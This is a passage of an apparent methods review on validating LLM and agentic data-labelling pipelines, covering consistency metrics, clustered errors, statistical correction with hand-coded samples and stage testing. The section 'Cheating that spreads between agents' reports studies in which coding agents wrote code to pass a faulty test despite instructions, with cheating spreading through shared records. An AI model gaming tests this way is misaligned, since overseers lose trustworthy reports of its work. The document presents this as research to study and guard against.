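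Outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test. With five runs, the share of run pairs in which one run is right and the other wrong is 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency), which gives the last column here:

| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Pairs with one right and one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 10% |
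| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 17% |
| Least accurate of the 15 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 10% |

The least accurate agent was as consistent as the most accurate one because it nearly always failed. While auditing their GAIA set-up, Rabanser and colleagues also found that a component missing from the test software had made the agent fail on every .xlsx spreadsheet. Before they fixed this, those tasks would have counted as perfectly consistent.

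Consistency also depends on the task. GPT-5.5's consistency score was 0.60 on GAIA but 0.83 on the airline help desk task, where it has fewer ways to proceed. A researcher therefore cannot apply a consistency score from a public test to a new pipeline, even if the pipeline uses the same model.

Newer models are much more accurate but only slightly more consistent. Accuracy rises from 60.3% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% in its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, while outcome consistency rises from 0.795 to 0.829. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models can solve a task in more ways. The newest of the 15 models dates from May 2026, so later ones may behave differently. Each test used only one agent design, and 26 airline tasks are too few for small differences to mean much.

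### Comparing traces

Two runs can reach the same value by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues compare the traces in two ways. One measure looks at how often each type of action occurs. The other counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. Take these two runs:

- search, open page, search, open page, finish
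- search, search, open page, open page, finish

The two sequences contain the same actions equally often, so the first measure, which compares the mix of actions, gives 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions among five actions, so the second measure, which compares their order, gives 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. On GAIA, the agents scored 0.71 to 0.90 on the first measure and 0.53 to 0.79 on the second. Another measure compares costs, which also varied considerably between runs on GAIA.

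For data collection, the choice of pages matters more than the order of the steps. Two runs can both search, open two pages and finish, yet collect information about two different men called Tomas Verel. Comparing the web addresses they opened would reveal this even though their types of action are the same.

### Faults, rewording and confidence

Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. To test it, Rabanser and colleagues made tool calls fail, changed details such as date formats, and reworded the tasks.

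On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 with simulated faults. The test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests because, according to the published pseudocode, the software retried each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore met a lasting fault in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Most of the faults were also obvious, such as timeouts and server errors. Only 2% were empty results, which are more dangerous in data collection because an agent can easily mistake one for proof that no page exists.

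Rewording had a larger effect. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five versions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Robustness to these versions on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slightly different reading of an open-ended question can lead to an entirely different search strategy. A researcher can keep the codebook's wording fixed, but names and job titles still vary in spelling and language from unit to unit. A score of 1 means that accuracy did not fall, though individual answers may still have changed.

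After each task, the agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how closely these ratings match the success rate. If calibration is good, about 80% of the answers rated 80 are right. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer has a higher rating than a wrong one, and random ratings would give about 0.5. Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA has not. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.79 for calibration and only 0.57 for discrimination. A researcher who wants to send doubtful values to a human coder needs good discrimination, and at 0.57 the least confident answers are only slightly more likely to be wrong than the rest.

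### When one unit affects another

The fourth condition is that the system labels each unit separately. A pipeline breaks it if an agent keeps a memory from one official to the next, if several agents share notes, or if a model revises the codebook after the first few hundred units. A researcher can also break it by accident. Karjus points out that earlier messages in a chat window affect later responses, so pasting in one text after another does not produce independent labels.

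Errors then come in clusters. Take the dataset that Afonso and colleagues describe, with local borrowing rules for 30 countries over 20 years. If the agent notes after the first year that a country has no debt limit, and reuses the note, one misreading can make all 20 values wrong. Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent units that would give equally precise results:

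effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of units, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a cluster. Suppose coders check all 600 values and find 90% of them correct. As an estimate of how accurate the procedure would be in a new run, that figure has these approximate margins of error:

| Correlation of errors within a country | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
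|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.1 | 207 | ±4.1 points |
| 0.3 | 90 | ±6.2 points |
| 1 | 30 | ±10.7 points |

At a correlation of 0.3, a pilot with 100 units from five countries contains only about as much information as 15 independent units. A random sample from the finished dataset can still show what share of its values is wrong, but a regression that treats the 600 errors as independent will give standard errors that are too small.

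Labelling each unit in its own run does not remove all the clustering, because twenty separate runs may all rely on the same misleading statute. They also share the model's tendencies.

A growing memory also breaks the third condition. In a pilot of 50 units the notes are short, but by the five-thousandth unit they may fill several pages and influence every search, so the last units go through a procedure that nobody has scored. Pan and colleagues would treat any lasting change that a system makes to itself as a new version that needs testing again.

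### Cheating that spreads between agents

The best evidence on what happens when agents see each other's work comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents solved problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass that test, and to report a task they could not complete. Even so, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

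Agents working in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, and results differed for other models. With gpt-4.1, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% once the record held a single accepted cheat, while with gpt-5.6-terra it rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

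Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. Vaid's two explanations are that the "accepted" label may work as permission and that the record also gives agents a method that passes. The second seems more likely in the reviewer experiment, because nearly every cheat was labelled "rejected".

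Cheating carried over to new problems less often when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. With a new agent, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours and no code was labelled "accepted". Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and the others in 2%. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

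These percentages do not carry over to labelling. Every task contained a trap that made honest work look like failure, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments did not test whether ordinary coding mistakes, which are not deliberate, also spread.

A data pipeline can have the same problem, though. If a format check requires a start year for every post, an agent that finds none can pass only by guessing. Later agents that can see which entries passed then have an example of guessing and apparent permission to do it. Letting "not found" pass the check removes the problem. Hiding rejected values from later agents also seems sensible, although Vaid did not test this.

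Warnings from other agents give partial protection. After a message in the team chat named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already showed it as accepted. In a labelling project, a critic that reviews values only after they have entered the shared record may therefore be too late.

### Separate runs or shared lessons

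Each of the usual safeguards deals with only part of the problem:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A separate run for each unit | One unit's error passing to the next through memory or notes | Errors from a shared source or from the model's habits |
| A protocol fixed before the run | Different rules for early and late units | Flaws in the rules that appear only at scale |
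| A pinned model version | Silent model updates | Changes on the web, and withdrawal of the version |
| Several runs per unit | Most chance errors, if the runs vote | Errors that every run repeats |

The drawback of labelling units separately is that the agent can't use what it learned from earlier ones. If it discovers that one country's official gazette prints every appointment, that knowledge could improve the data on hundreds of officials. Pipal and colleagues saw a gain of this kind for some models when they batched tweets.

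The research question determines whether the gain in accuracy justifies the dependence between labels. Suppose separate runs get 85% of the 600 borrowing rules right, and runs with shared notes get 90%. The separate runs make 90 errors, scattered over the 30 countries. The runs with shared notes make only 60, but in the worst case these cover all 20 years of three countries. Shared notes will often be the better choice for estimating the overall share of governments with a debt limit, but they could ruin a comparison between countries, because three countries would have no correct values.

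A researcher can get much of the benefit by letting the agents share what they find during a pilot, then fixing the notes before the full run. A person reviews the notes, and the full run uses the same final version for every unit. The pilot units go through the full procedure again so that they follow the same rules as the rest. Afonso and colleagues' fixed protocol allows this, as long as the learning ends before data collection begins.

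The content of the notes also matters. With a note about where to look, such as "The gazette prints all appointments", the next agent still has to read the evidence for its own unit. But a mistake will spread if the note supplies the answer, as in "This country has no debt limit". To measure the notes' influence on the data, a researcher can run a random subset of units both with and without them. Some values will differ by chance, so the researcher needs to compare the number of differences with the number between two runs that both use the notes.

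## What a random sample of complete runs can establish

There is a strong case for validating an agentic pipeline in the same way as single-pass annotation, even if its agents search the web, share notes and rarely follow the same steps twice. The researcher draws units at random from the finished dataset, has people establish the right values independently, and counts the mismatches. The count includes every wrong value in the sample, whether it came from a missed page, a bad summary or a faulty check by a critic agent. Karjus makes a similar argument about the newer tools in general, that the basic logic by which measurements support claims remains "mostly unchanged".

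### Why the number of stages drops out

Let e_i be 1 if the final value for unit i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error rate of a dataset with N units is

E = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N) / N.

If every unit has the same chance of entering the sample, the share of wrong values in the sample equals E on average. If 20 of 200 sampled values are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 4.2 percentage points. The calculation is the same whether each value came from a single call or a run of 40 steps, and the estimate already includes the effect of any steps that compounded or repaired earlier errors.

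The argument has three premises: the sample is drawn at random from all the units, the scored values are the ones in the dataset, and the reference labels are correct and independent of the system. The surest way to meet the second is to finish the full run before drawing the sample. The sample will then include units processed before and after any model update, which a pilot cannot do.

Unlike the usual check on single-pass labels, this method doesn't require the coder and the pipeline to read the same pages, because it compares the facts they report rather than their readings of a text. If the premises hold and the researcher only wants to know what share of the values is wrong, the objection is correct and the older method doesn't need to be replaced.

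### What the average leaves open

The reference labels may be very expensive. A coder might need one minute to decide whether a news item reports a protest, but three hours to research an official's career from scratch. At those speeds, the costs for a dataset with a 10% error rate would be:

| Units checked | 95% margin | Hours for news items | Hours for careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 1.7 | 300 |
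| 200 | ±4.2 points | 3.3 | 600 |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 6.7 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 16.7 | 3,000 |

A reference pooled from several systems' findings takes less work to build, but it omits anything they all missed. Small samples are likely to miss rare errors, such as those from planted pages, and no sample can measure changes that happen after it is drawn.

The error rate also does not show which stage failed. An error rate of 10% could come entirely from the search or entirely from the coding, which need different remedies. *ADOPT* (2025), a method for improving the prompts in multi-step pipelines, is motivated by this problem, in which the correct final answer is often known but labels for the individual calls are hard to obtain.

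Checking only the final output can also make errors hard to repair. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examined chains of agents for financial analysis in which each agent received only the text written by the previous one. An automatic check at the end lowered the share of errors that survived only slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%, because earlier rewriting had removed the information needed to verify the claims. Checks between the stages lowered it to 16.2%. Human coders who search afresh aren't limited to the rewritten text, so this result doesn't count against using them to estimate the error rate.

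### A false difference between two groups

An average also hides differential error, which can change the research result. Imagine a study of whether officials worked in business before entering government. It compares two equally large groups of countries, one with rich documentation and one with poor documentation. In both groups, 40% of officials have a business background. The pipeline never invents one, but it misses more of them where documentation is poor:

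| | Rich documentation | Poor documentation | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Real cases found | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Reported share | 38% | 28% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 88% | 93% |

The data show a ten-point gap where none exists. The pooled accuracy of 93% would satisfy most reviewers, and checking only the officials recorded as having a business background would turn up no mistakes. More data would make the false gap look more certain. With 10,000 officials in each group, its standard error is about 0.7 points, which puts the gap some 15 standard errors from zero.

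Single-pass labels can have the same problem. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a 7-billion-parameter model had labelled as remote or not remote. The model hardly ever labelled a non-remote job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote ones. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Long postings are usually for better-paid jobs, so among otherwise similar remote jobs, the missed ones paid about 8% more.

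With the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable on-site jobs. After correction, the difference was about 15%. When Farahat kept the same number of misses but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared, so which jobs the model missed mattered more than how many. In 200 resamples the same size as the data, the uncorrected 95% confidence interval never contained the benchmark value.

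Evidence is harder to find in long job postings and for poorly documented careers than for other units. An agentic pipeline is probably more prone to errors from this difference, because the amount of evidence it finds varies from unit to unit even before anyone reads it.

### Adding the average mistake back

A hand-coded sample can be used to correct an estimate as well as to score it. For a simple share, the correction is

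corrected share = pipeline's share in all units + average of (reference label − pipeline's label) in the sample.

In the group with poor documentation, the difference in brackets is 1 for the 12% of officials whose business background the pipeline missed, and 0 for everyone else. The corrected share is 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40. With 200 hand-coded officials, its standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or about 2.3 points. If we used only the 200 hand labels, the standard error would be √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200), or about 3.5 points.

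The corrected estimate is more precise because the sample only has to measure the pipeline's mistakes, which vary less than the officials' careers do. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) express such gains as an effective sample size. Here, the 200 labels give the same precision as about 455 labels used on their own.

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which also covers regression coefficients. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a closely related method called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with a corrected value,

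Ỹ = ĝ + (R / π)(Y − ĝ).

Y is the reference label, R is 1 for hand-coded units and 0 for the others, and π is the probability that a unit enters the hand-coded sample. The prediction ĝ comes from a statistical model, trained on the hand-coded units, that predicts Y from the LLM's label and any other useful information. The method splits the data and predicts each part with a model trained on the rest, so that predictions are not evaluated on the cases used to fit them.

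A single corrected value can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, but a regression on the corrected values gives the right coefficients on average in large samples. If 200 of 10,000 officials from the group with poor documentation are hand-coded, π is 0.02. For simplicity, ĝ here is the pipeline's own label. If the pipeline missed an official's business background and the coders found it, the corrected value is 0 + (1 / 0.02) × (1 − 0) = 50. A sample of 200 should contain about 24 such officials, who add 1,200 to the 2,800 cases that the pipeline found. The total is 4,000 out of 10,000, which is the correct 40%.

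The method is appealing because it allows the LLM's errors to follow any pattern. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real misinformation dataset, where the LLM was 77.6% accurate, uncorrected intervals for the share of misinformation contained the true value in 0.6% of trials. With 100 hand labels and the correction, the intervals contained it in 96.2% of trials.

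A corrected estimate is sometimes less precise than one from the hand labels alone. Suppose a rare category has a true share of 5%, and a pipeline finds half the real cases and wrongly flags 3% of all units. The pipeline is 94.5% accurate, but with 200 hand labels, the simple correction has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the hand labels alone. Gligorić and colleagues avoid this with power tuning, which multiplies the pipeline's labels by a number λ between 0 (ignore them) and 1 (use them fully). In this example, the best λ is about 0.43, which lowers the standard error to 1.4 points.

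### Where agentic pipelines strain the assumptions

Design-based supervised learning requires every unit to have a known, non-zero chance of being hand-coded. Egami and colleagues add that the collection must be complete from the outset and that the reference labels must be accurate. A fixed list of officials meets the sampling requirement, but a dataset whose rows are the posts an agent found does not, because a post the agent missed has no row and so cannot be sampled. All 100 sampled rows could be correct even if the agent missed a third of the posts. The researcher should sample officials instead of rows and have coders compile each sampled official's full career.

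Accurate reference labels are harder to get because the coders work from the same poor documentation. If they find 98% of the business backgrounds in the first group and 85% in the second, the correction moves the estimates to 39.2% and 34%, leaving a false gap of about five points. The confidence intervals would not account for this error, because the correction can only align the pipeline's values with the coders'.

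Reference data can be wrong even when the source text clearly contains the answer. In Farahat's data, 86% of the postings that seemed to be false positives were remote according to their text, and the employer's entry was wrong. Knowing other variables can also bias coders. When a reader could see the salary, their judgments about remote work followed pay about three times as steeply as in a blind reading, although Farahat calls this difference suggestive, not conclusive. But hiding every sentence about pay also removed the evidence of remote work in 6% to 12% of postings. Blinding is even harder on the open web, where a coder who looks up an official's early career will probably also learn how it ended.

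Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the method to coders who make mistakes. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert settles the right answer for a random part of it. One correction uses the expert's answers to adjust the coders' labels, and a second uses the adjusted labels to correct the automated ones:

Ỹ = ĝ + (R / π)(μ̂ − ĝ) + (R·V / (π·ρ))(A − μ̂).

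A is the expert's answer, V is 1 if the expert reviewed the unit, ρ is the probability that the expert reviews a sampled unit, and μ̂ is the prediction of the expert's answer from the coders' labels and other information. In experiments, this method reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert-reviewed cases.

For data on officials' careers, research assistants could search quickly for information on 400 officials, and a country specialist could search thoroughly on 100 of them. The specialist must also review some cases on which the assistants agree, because two assistants who both find nothing will agree even though they may have missed evidence that the specialist knows how to find.

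Chew and Williams, like Egami and colleagues, treat the automated system as a source of labels and do not model what happens inside it, so their methods need no extra term for a pipeline with many stages. The trace could still make the corrections more precise, because the prediction ĝ may use any information available for every unit, such as the number of pages the agent opened or whether its searches failed. If failed searches predict missed business careers, a ĝ that uses them leaves less error for the sample to correct. A poorly chosen ĝ makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

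If the results are meant to apply beyond this one run, the standard errors must still account for clustered mistakes, such as those from shared notes. A dataset that grows every year needs new hand labels each year, because next year's units had no chance of entering this year's sample.

### How often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 published datasets, with several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the LLM's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the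 human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

The rate of wrong conclusions was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. With GPT-4o, 26% of the hypotheses without a difference appeared to have one, and 32% of the differences in the human labels disappeared. High scores did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk also had no clear relation to how well the human coders agreed.

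The models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The criterion for a wrong conclusion is also strict near the significance threshold. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the LLM's give p = 0.06, the LLM's result counts as wrong even though the two estimates may be almost identical. Baumann and colleagues found the highest error rates close to p = 0.05, but also many errors further away.

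Baumann and colleagues found that a researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. The figure was still 69.7% with only the seven best models. They therefore recommend registering the model and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried. Their tasks were all single-pass labelling. An agentic pipeline adds choices about sources, step limits and stopping rules, so researchers who use one have at least as much to register.

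They also compared several ways of using a hand-coded sample. Replacing some of the LLM's labels with human ones, without statistical correction, left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Using only 100 human labels and no LLM gave a rate of about 10%. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference, the method by Gligorić and colleagues, brought the rate down to about the intended 5%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrected analyses missed more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

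The uncorrected analysis detects more differences because it treats thousands of faulty labels as certain, so its extra detections are a weaker argument against correction than they seem. In the example of the two groups of countries, 200 hand labels per group give the corrected gap a standard error of about 2.5 points. These 400 labels can't reliably detect a real gap of four points, which would reach significance only about a third of the time.

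Human labels alone did better on average than the corrections, and even 1,000 human labels left a risk of about 20%. In theory, good LLM labels should make the estimate more precise, but many of the LLM labels in the study were poor. Correcting with poor labels improves precision little and can add noise, as in the example of the rare category. It is therefore sensible to compute both estimates and compare their standard errors.

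### How many units to check, and which ones

Fang and colleagues advise setting the required level of agreement before annotation begins and basing it on the planned analysis. The same advice applies to the number of hand labels. A sample of 200 may be enough to estimate an overall error rate, but if the dataset covers 30 countries, the sample contains only about seven units from each. A country with no errors among its seven units could still have an error rate of 35%.

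Fang and colleagues also recommend stratifying the sample, which means drawing separately from each group that the analysis will compare. If only 1,000 of 10,000 officials come from poorly documented countries, a simple random sample of 200 includes about 20 of them. If the error rate in this group is 12%, there is a 29% chance that the sample contains at most one of the group's mistakes. A sample of 100 officials from each group would contain about 12 mistakes in the poorly documented group and two in the other, where the error rate is 2%. The overall error rate is then the average of the two rates, weighted by the groups' true sizes: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%.

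Stratifying by the value that the pipeline recorded also helps. Missed cases are among the units recorded as "no", usually the larger part of the dataset, and Farahat calculates that a random sample of 250 job postings would include only about 18 missed cases. Farahat's audit therefore draws from both the flagged and the unflagged postings, and most heavily where missed remote jobs are likely. However, a single posting read from the largest unflagged group can represent 300 postings, so one coding mistake there has a large effect.

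When there are many groups, each group's correction is based on few labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) examines ways to use information from related tasks, on the grounds that an LLM's systematic mistakes often recur across tasks. In a dataset on many countries, mistakes in one country might similarly help predict mistakes in its neighbours, though a country with unusual sources would still need its own sample.

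Confidence-driven inference chooses which texts humans label by how likely the LLM is to be wrong. The LLM labels every text and states its confidence. As human labels come in, researchers fit a statistical model that predicts the LLM's error from its confidence. The chance that a text goes to a human coder, π, rises with the square root of its predicted squared error. Weighting each human-labelled text by 1 / π corrects for the over-sampling of difficult texts. On tasks about politeness, stance and media bias, Gligorić and colleagues needed over 25% fewer human labels for the same precision.

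The gain depends on how well the confidence figures identify errors. In the group with poor documentation, suppose the pipeline marks 20% of its values as doubtful, and 44% of these are wrong, compared with 4% of the others. The overall error rate is still 12%. Checking 78 doubtful values and 122 others, instead of 200 at random, lowers the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.8. If doubtful values were no more likely to be wrong than the rest, there would be no gain. Rabanser and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence was often a weak guide to which answers were wrong. Failed searches or disagreement between two runs may be better signals, and the method can use them in the same way.

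Whatever the confidence signal, coders must also check some of the high-confidence values. The shipping executive's career may look complete and consistent, so the pipeline could assign high confidence to a record about the wrong Tomas Verel.

When each label takes hours, a researcher will want to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals are not designed for repeated looks, so stopping this way can make them misleading. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines adaptive selection of units with intervals that remain valid after every look. In a test with poorly calibrated predictions, this method reached the desired precision with fewer human labels than the comparison methods.

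### Doing without human labels

Two 2026 proposals are designed to work without reference labels. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, combine at least three imperfect sets of labels, for instance from different LLMs. They estimate each set's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the sets, then correct the analysis for those errors.

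In a simple example, three pipelines each find 70% of the business backgrounds and never invent one, and the true share is again 40%. If their misses are independent, the first two both find a business background for 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 19.6% of officials, and all three do so for 13.7%. The third pipeline therefore finds 70% of the cases that the first two both find. This is also the share of all real cases it finds, so dividing its reported share of 28% by 0.70 recovers the true 40%.

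If all three miss the same officials because no page mentions their business careers, the calculation fails. Every pair then agrees on 28% of officials, the third pipeline confirms all of them, and the method wrongly estimates that the pipelines find everyone and that the true share is 28%. Egami and Shin relax the assumption so that labels only have to be independent among units with the same true label and the same observed features, such as the difficulty of the text, and they provide tests for violations. These refinements help when the shared cause is measurable, but there is little to measure when no page exists, and different LLMs often make the same mistakes anyway.

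Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, tests an LLM's label by having the LLM write new passages from it. If the LLM labels a passage "negative", it writes many passages of the same kind with negative sentiment. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning, measures how similar the new passages are to the original. The label fails if the similarity is lower than expected for passages that really were written from that label.

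Two preliminary tests guard against circular reasoning. First, the LLM must recover the right label from the passages it wrote, in at least 90% of cases in Hansen's experiments. Second, passages written from different labels must be clearly distinguishable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, all five example passages passed when the labels were positive, neutral and negative. On a five-point scale, two failed the first test because the model recovered the label "mostly negative" from its own passages only 5% to 7% of the time. This is useful to know before paying coders to apply such a scale.

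Hansen also tested sentences from financial news that people had already labelled. Where the human coders had all agreed, 82% of the LLM's labels passed the test and 92% matched the human ones. Where the coders had often disagreed, 68% passed and 65% matched. The two rates are fairly close in each group, but the labels that passed were not always the ones that matched. When the LLM labelled a sentence positive and people had labelled it neutral, the LLM's label passed about half the time. Hansen suggests that the LLM noticed economic meaning that the coders overlooked. Another possibility is that the same model made the same misjudgment when labelling and when writing.

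Hansen acknowledges that the test cannot detect errors that cancel out. For example, it would miss a model that swaps positive and negative both when labelling texts and when writing them. The result also depends on the embedding model and on how the researcher describes the passages to be written. The test cannot be used for some labels, such as hate speech, which a model may recognise but refuse to produce.

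For an agentic pipeline, the larger difficulty is that the test takes the text as given. It could check whether a label fits a page the agent retrieved, but not whether the page was the right one. A passage written from the label "worked in business" might closely resemble the shipping executive's profile, and the label would pass even though the profile is of the wrong man. The test also can't be used when the agent found no page, because there is no text to compare with the passage.

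## Checking stages, sources and actions

Checking a random sample of finished values shows how often a pipeline is wrong. To improve the pipeline, a researcher also needs to know which stage fails, whether the cited pages support the values, and what else the agent did during the run. Much of this checking takes less work than researching careers from scratch, because the checker can start from the pipeline's saved pages and logs.

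### Stage tests and replacement tests

In a stage test, the researcher gives one stage a correct input and scores only that stage's output. In a replacement test, the researcher runs the whole pipeline but swaps one stage's output for a correct one, then records how much the final score rises.

Imagine a pipeline that records the year in which officials took up a certain post. A search finds pages, a summary condenses them, a coder enters the year, and a critic reviews it. For 200 officials, people have established the right year, saved a page that states it and written a correct summary. The pipeline gets 140 of the 200 years right. The stage tests give these results:

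| Stage | Input supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Name and post | Right page for 167 of 200 |
| Summary | The right page | Year kept in 182 of 200 |
| Coding | A correct summary | Right year for 180 of 200 |
| Critique | Correct summaries, with 180 right years and 20 wrong ones | Corrects 8 wrong years and spoils 4 right ones |

The replacement tests start at the front of the pipeline:

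| Output replaced with a correct one | Final years right | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | |
| Search | 168 | 28 |
| Summary | 184 | 16 |
| Coding | 196 | 12 |

The critic causes the last four errors by changing correct years. Supplying the critic with correct years produces 56 more correct values than the original run, but only 12 of these correct the coder's own mistakes. The other 44 are for officials for whom the search or the summary had already failed. The search missed 33 pages, but supplying them adds only 28 correct values because later stages still get some of those officials wrong.

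The researcher tests the critic's contribution by switching it off. When the summaries are correct, 180 of the years are right without the critic and 184 with it. The critic helps less in the full pipeline, where it reads only the summary and so cannot detect that the page describes a different man with the same name.

In this example, improving the search could help the most, although 28 is probably optimistic. People pick clear pages for a test, and even a much better search would return messier ones.

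*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used replacements of this kind on questions about a simulated online shop. Many of the answers required combining tables with customer reviews or sales scripts. When given the correct evidence, the models answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, so almost all of their difficulty was in finding and connecting the evidence.

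A stage can also do worse inside a pipeline for reasons unrelated to its input. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build the seven stages of an analysis of fruit-fly videos, first one at a time and then all together. Most agents could build the stages that align the flies' paths and track their body parts when each was a separate task, but they failed more often when they had to build the whole pipeline. The researchers scored these stages independently of earlier output, so errors from earlier stages cannot explain the drop. They suggest that agents struggle with long instructions and long tasks. If one agent searches, summarises and codes in a single conversation, testing each stage separately may therefore overstate its performance.

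Pipelines also lose information between stages. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) kept the model, the stages and their prompts fixed, and reported losses of up to 40.5 percentage points from the way stages passed on their results. On a set of arithmetic problems, filler text did not recover the loss, which suggests that the later stage needed the original problem and not just a longer input. The paper recommends supplying the original again after a hand-off that loses information. For biographies, that could mean giving the coder the passage behind each date as well as the summary. Giving it every full page would bring back the overload that Zhu and colleagues observed.

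### Which stage's mistakes reach the dataset

The stage that makes the most mistakes can do less damage than another stage. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems that write research reports with citations. For each sampled sentence, an LLM judge checked whether the agent's inputs supported it, whether those inputs had citations, and whether the agent had carried the citations over.

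In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agents that take research notes made mistakes in 70.8% of their sentences, and the agent that assembles the report made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences. But when Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in the final reports, they found that 84.7% had started with the assembling agent, partly because not everything in the notes ends up in the report.

Replacing the notes with extracts from the cited pages raised the share of claims with adequate citations from 64.5% to 69.7%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the agent not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains are uncertain. Most of the errors in AI-Q's reports were also missing or incomplete citations. About 31% were statements that the agent's inputs did not support, which would worry a researcher building a dataset more.

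Some stage checks need no reference labels and can run on every unit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, state conditions that must hold before and after each step. Ordinary software checks those it can, and an LLM judges the rest. In the example, a saved page must contain the official's name, every year in the summary must occur in a saved page, and no post may end before it starts. On software and paper-reading tasks, workflow designs that passed a consistency check before running did about 12% better on average than designs that failed it. A wrong value can still pass, since the page about the wrong Tomas Verel would meet all three conditions.

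### Does the source support the value?

For each value with a citation, a checker confirms that the cited page exists, that the quotation appears on it, and that the quotation supports the value for that unit. Software can run the first two checks on the whole dataset, but the third needs a human reader or a tested model judge.

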